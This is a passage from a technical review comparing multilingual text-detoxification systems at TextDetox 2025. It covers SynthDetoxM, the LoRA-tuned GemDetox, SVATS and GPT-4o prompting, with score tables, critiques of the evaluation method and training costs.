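mT0-XL, trained on all the pairs, scores higher than every prompted model in the comparison, including several that generated its training data. One explanation is that mT0-XL was trained on the best of several models' rewrites, while each prompted model produced only one rewrite per test sentence. Its lead over Qwen 2.5 ranges from 0.027 in Spanish to 0.118 in Russian.

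The comparison leaves out Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the nine models and one of the main contributors in German, Spanish and French. It also includes no proprietary models, which the developers acknowledge as a weakness. ChrF1 may also explain part of why the prompted models scored lower, but the developers do not report the separate scores needed to check this.

Results from TextDetox 2025 are less favourable. Nikita Sushko, one of SynthDetoxM's developers, entered a model fine-tuned on SynthDetoxM's pairs, the 400 human pairs per language and another synthetic set. According to Dementieva and colleagues, the model averaged 0.628 in the nine original languages, below the mT0 baseline (0.675) and zero-shot GPT-4 (0.637). It scored below mT0 even in the four languages SynthDetoxM covers. The LLM judge, however, scored it above mT0 in German, French and Russian, and its Russian score of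 0.835 was the highest of any entry.

### Fine-tuning Gemma 3 12B

*GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* describes the entry with the highest automatic averages, 0.685 in the nine languages with training pairs and 0.643 in the six without. Its developers fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes each weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction to it:

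W = W₀ + (α / r) · AB

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. With d = k = 4,000 and r = 16, the correction has 128,000 trainable numbers, while the full matrix has 16 million. Across the whole model, the team trained about 65 million weights, or 0.55% of the total.

The team started with 3,600 human pairs from the nine original languages and translated each into the six new ones, which added 21,600 pairs. In a later round, the team used the partly trained Gemma to rewrite toxic sentences that had no rewrites, then trained it further on the results. The system is therefore a fine-tuned large model that also writes some of its own training data.

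It also uses prompting, and each request contains four reasoning steps, a list of the toxic words found in the sentence, and the three most similar pairs from the training data. The team's development results show how J changed as they added these parts, with each row including the changes above it.

| Version | J, nine languages | Change | J, six languages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B, zero-shot | 0.562 | – | 0.514 | – |
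| With examples | 0.584 | +0.022 | 0.499 | −0.015 |
| 12B instead of 4B | 0.643 | +0.059 | 0.585 | +0.086 |
| With reasoning steps | 0.650 | +0.007 | 0.592 | +0.007 |
| After more training | 0.685 | +0.035 | 0.607 | +0.015 |
| After the final round | 0.692 | +0.007 | 0.642 | +0.035 |

The larger model brought the biggest single gain in both groups of languages. The paper's abstract lists gains of 0.081 from examples and 0.088 from reasoning, but both are measured from the first row and so include the gain from switching to the 12B model. Reasoning alone added 0.007, about as much as it added for GPT-4 under the 2024 scheme.

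Fine-tuning's contribution is less clear. Scores rise by 0.042 in the nine languages and 0.050 in the six over the last two rows of the table. But the team trained in three rounds, and the table shows only two gains after the reasoning steps, so the earlier scores may already include the first round. The published results contain no clear comparison of the same 12B model and prompt before and after all the training.

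Choosing among outputs may also have helped. The system writes three candidates per sentence, and the team describes keeping the one with the highest J, calculated with a human reference. The competition published only the toxic half of each test pair, so it is unclear which references the team used for the test set. If they had the real references, selecting outputs this way would inflate the result, as choosing by the official score may have done for MetaDetox.

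The system still makes mistakes that a moderator would notice. The developers read 150 outputs per language and found about 30% of the Amharic ones ungrammatical or meaningless. In French and Italian, the model sometimes replaced a vulgar insult with the word for "idiots", which is milder but still insulting.

### Small models and few-shot GPT-4o

In *SVATS at PAN 2025 TextDetox*, Kozlovskiy, Tantry and colleagues (2025) compared smaller fine-tuned models with GPT-4o. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 in several configurations, then used the best system for each language.

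The team made some of its training pairs by having DeepSeek-V3 turn about 232,000 English comments from a well-moderated website toxic, using words from the competition's lists. In the running example, DeepSeek-V3 would start with "so why would anyone believe this person?" and insert an insult. The model being trained then learns to produce the neutral text, which a person wrote, so it is less likely to pick up a language model's style. The team translated these pairs into the other languages. For a second set, the team had another model write the neutral texts.

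GPT-4o prompted with examples beat the team's other systems only in Hindi, where it scored 0.593 and the best fine-tuned model scored 0.577. The team says its prompted models overcorrected the informal writing of web comments and sometimes left subtle toxicity in place.

This is weak evidence against prompting, because the GPT-4o prompt does not seem to have worked well. In Spanish, GPT-4o scored at most 0.672, the team's second-best result, while the organisers' older GPT-4 scored 0.708 with a basic zero-shot prompt. Zero-shot GPT-4 also beat the team's final Hindi entry, at 0.605.

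Across the 15 languages, the final entry beats zero-shot GPT-4 in nine, but two of those wins are little evidence about fine-tuning. In Tatar, the team used the Delete baseline. In Amharic, its fine-tuned Gemma has the same scores as an unchanged copy of the input, 0.461 on the automatic J and 0.380 from the judge, so the model probably changed almost nothing. The scores Kozlovskiy and colleagues list for choosing each language's system are identical to the official test results. They seem to have chosen the systems on the test set, which would make the entry look a little better than it is.

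In the team's smaller experiments with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma, LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning, with a J of 0.72 against 0.73 in Ukrainian and 0.70 against 0.67 in Russian. Filtering the training pairs by the competition's metrics raised the average by only about 0.01. When the team trained the model on English alone, it often translated sentences from other languages into English while detoxifying them, which is a serious fault in a moderation tool even if the English is accurate.

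### Size and cost

The table compares systems in TextDetox 2025 by size and average J. In each pair of scores, the first is for the nine original languages and the second is for the six new ones.

| System | Parameters | Automatic J | Judge J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GemDetox, fine-tuned Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0.685 / 0.643 | 0.798 / 0.720 |
| MetaDetox, prompted DeepSeek | not stated | 0.685 / 0.609 | 0.812 / 0.691 |
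| mT0-XL, fine-tuned | 3.7 billion | 0.675 / 0.572 | 0.768 / 0.641 |
| SVATS, mostly fine-tuned | 4 or 7 billion | 0.656 / 0.599 | 0.723 / 0.662 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | not stated | 0.637 / 0.579 | 0.715 / 0.662 |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | not stated | 0.636 / 0.578 | 0.768 / 0.718 |

In the nine original languages, GemDetox leads MetaDetox by 0.0002 on the automatic score and trails it by 0.014 under the judge. It leads more clearly in the six new languages, by about 0.03 on both measures. mT0-XL comes within 0.010 of GemDetox in the nine languages with less than a third of the parameters, but it falls well behind in languages for which it had no training pairs. Rykov and colleagues had already fine-tuned mT0 for detoxification, but the GemDetox paper mistakes it for a zero-shot baseline and concludes that training for the task brings only modest improvements.

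Training a model of this size takes fairly little compute. All three rounds of training for *GemDetox* took about three hours on a single Nvidia A100 with 80 GB of memory. *GemDetox* also compressed Gemma's weights to 4 bits each, which keeps the model's memory use below 24 GB.

Writing the data costs even less. ParaDeHate cost $3.39 in OpenAI fees, or about 0.04 cents per pair, according to *LLM in the Loop*. ParaDetox's human-written data cost about 4 cents per accepted rewrite, but that price included independent checks of each rewrite, which ParaDeHate most obviously lacks.

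The same bill gives a rough cost for running a prompted rewriter. GPT-4o mini processed 11,905 posts for about 28 cents per 1,000, including the checks and repeated attempts. MetaDetox's 15 candidates per sentence would need far more computation. None of the teams reports what its fine-tuned model costs to run per sentence, so these figures can't show how many posts a platform would have to process before training its own model became cheaper.
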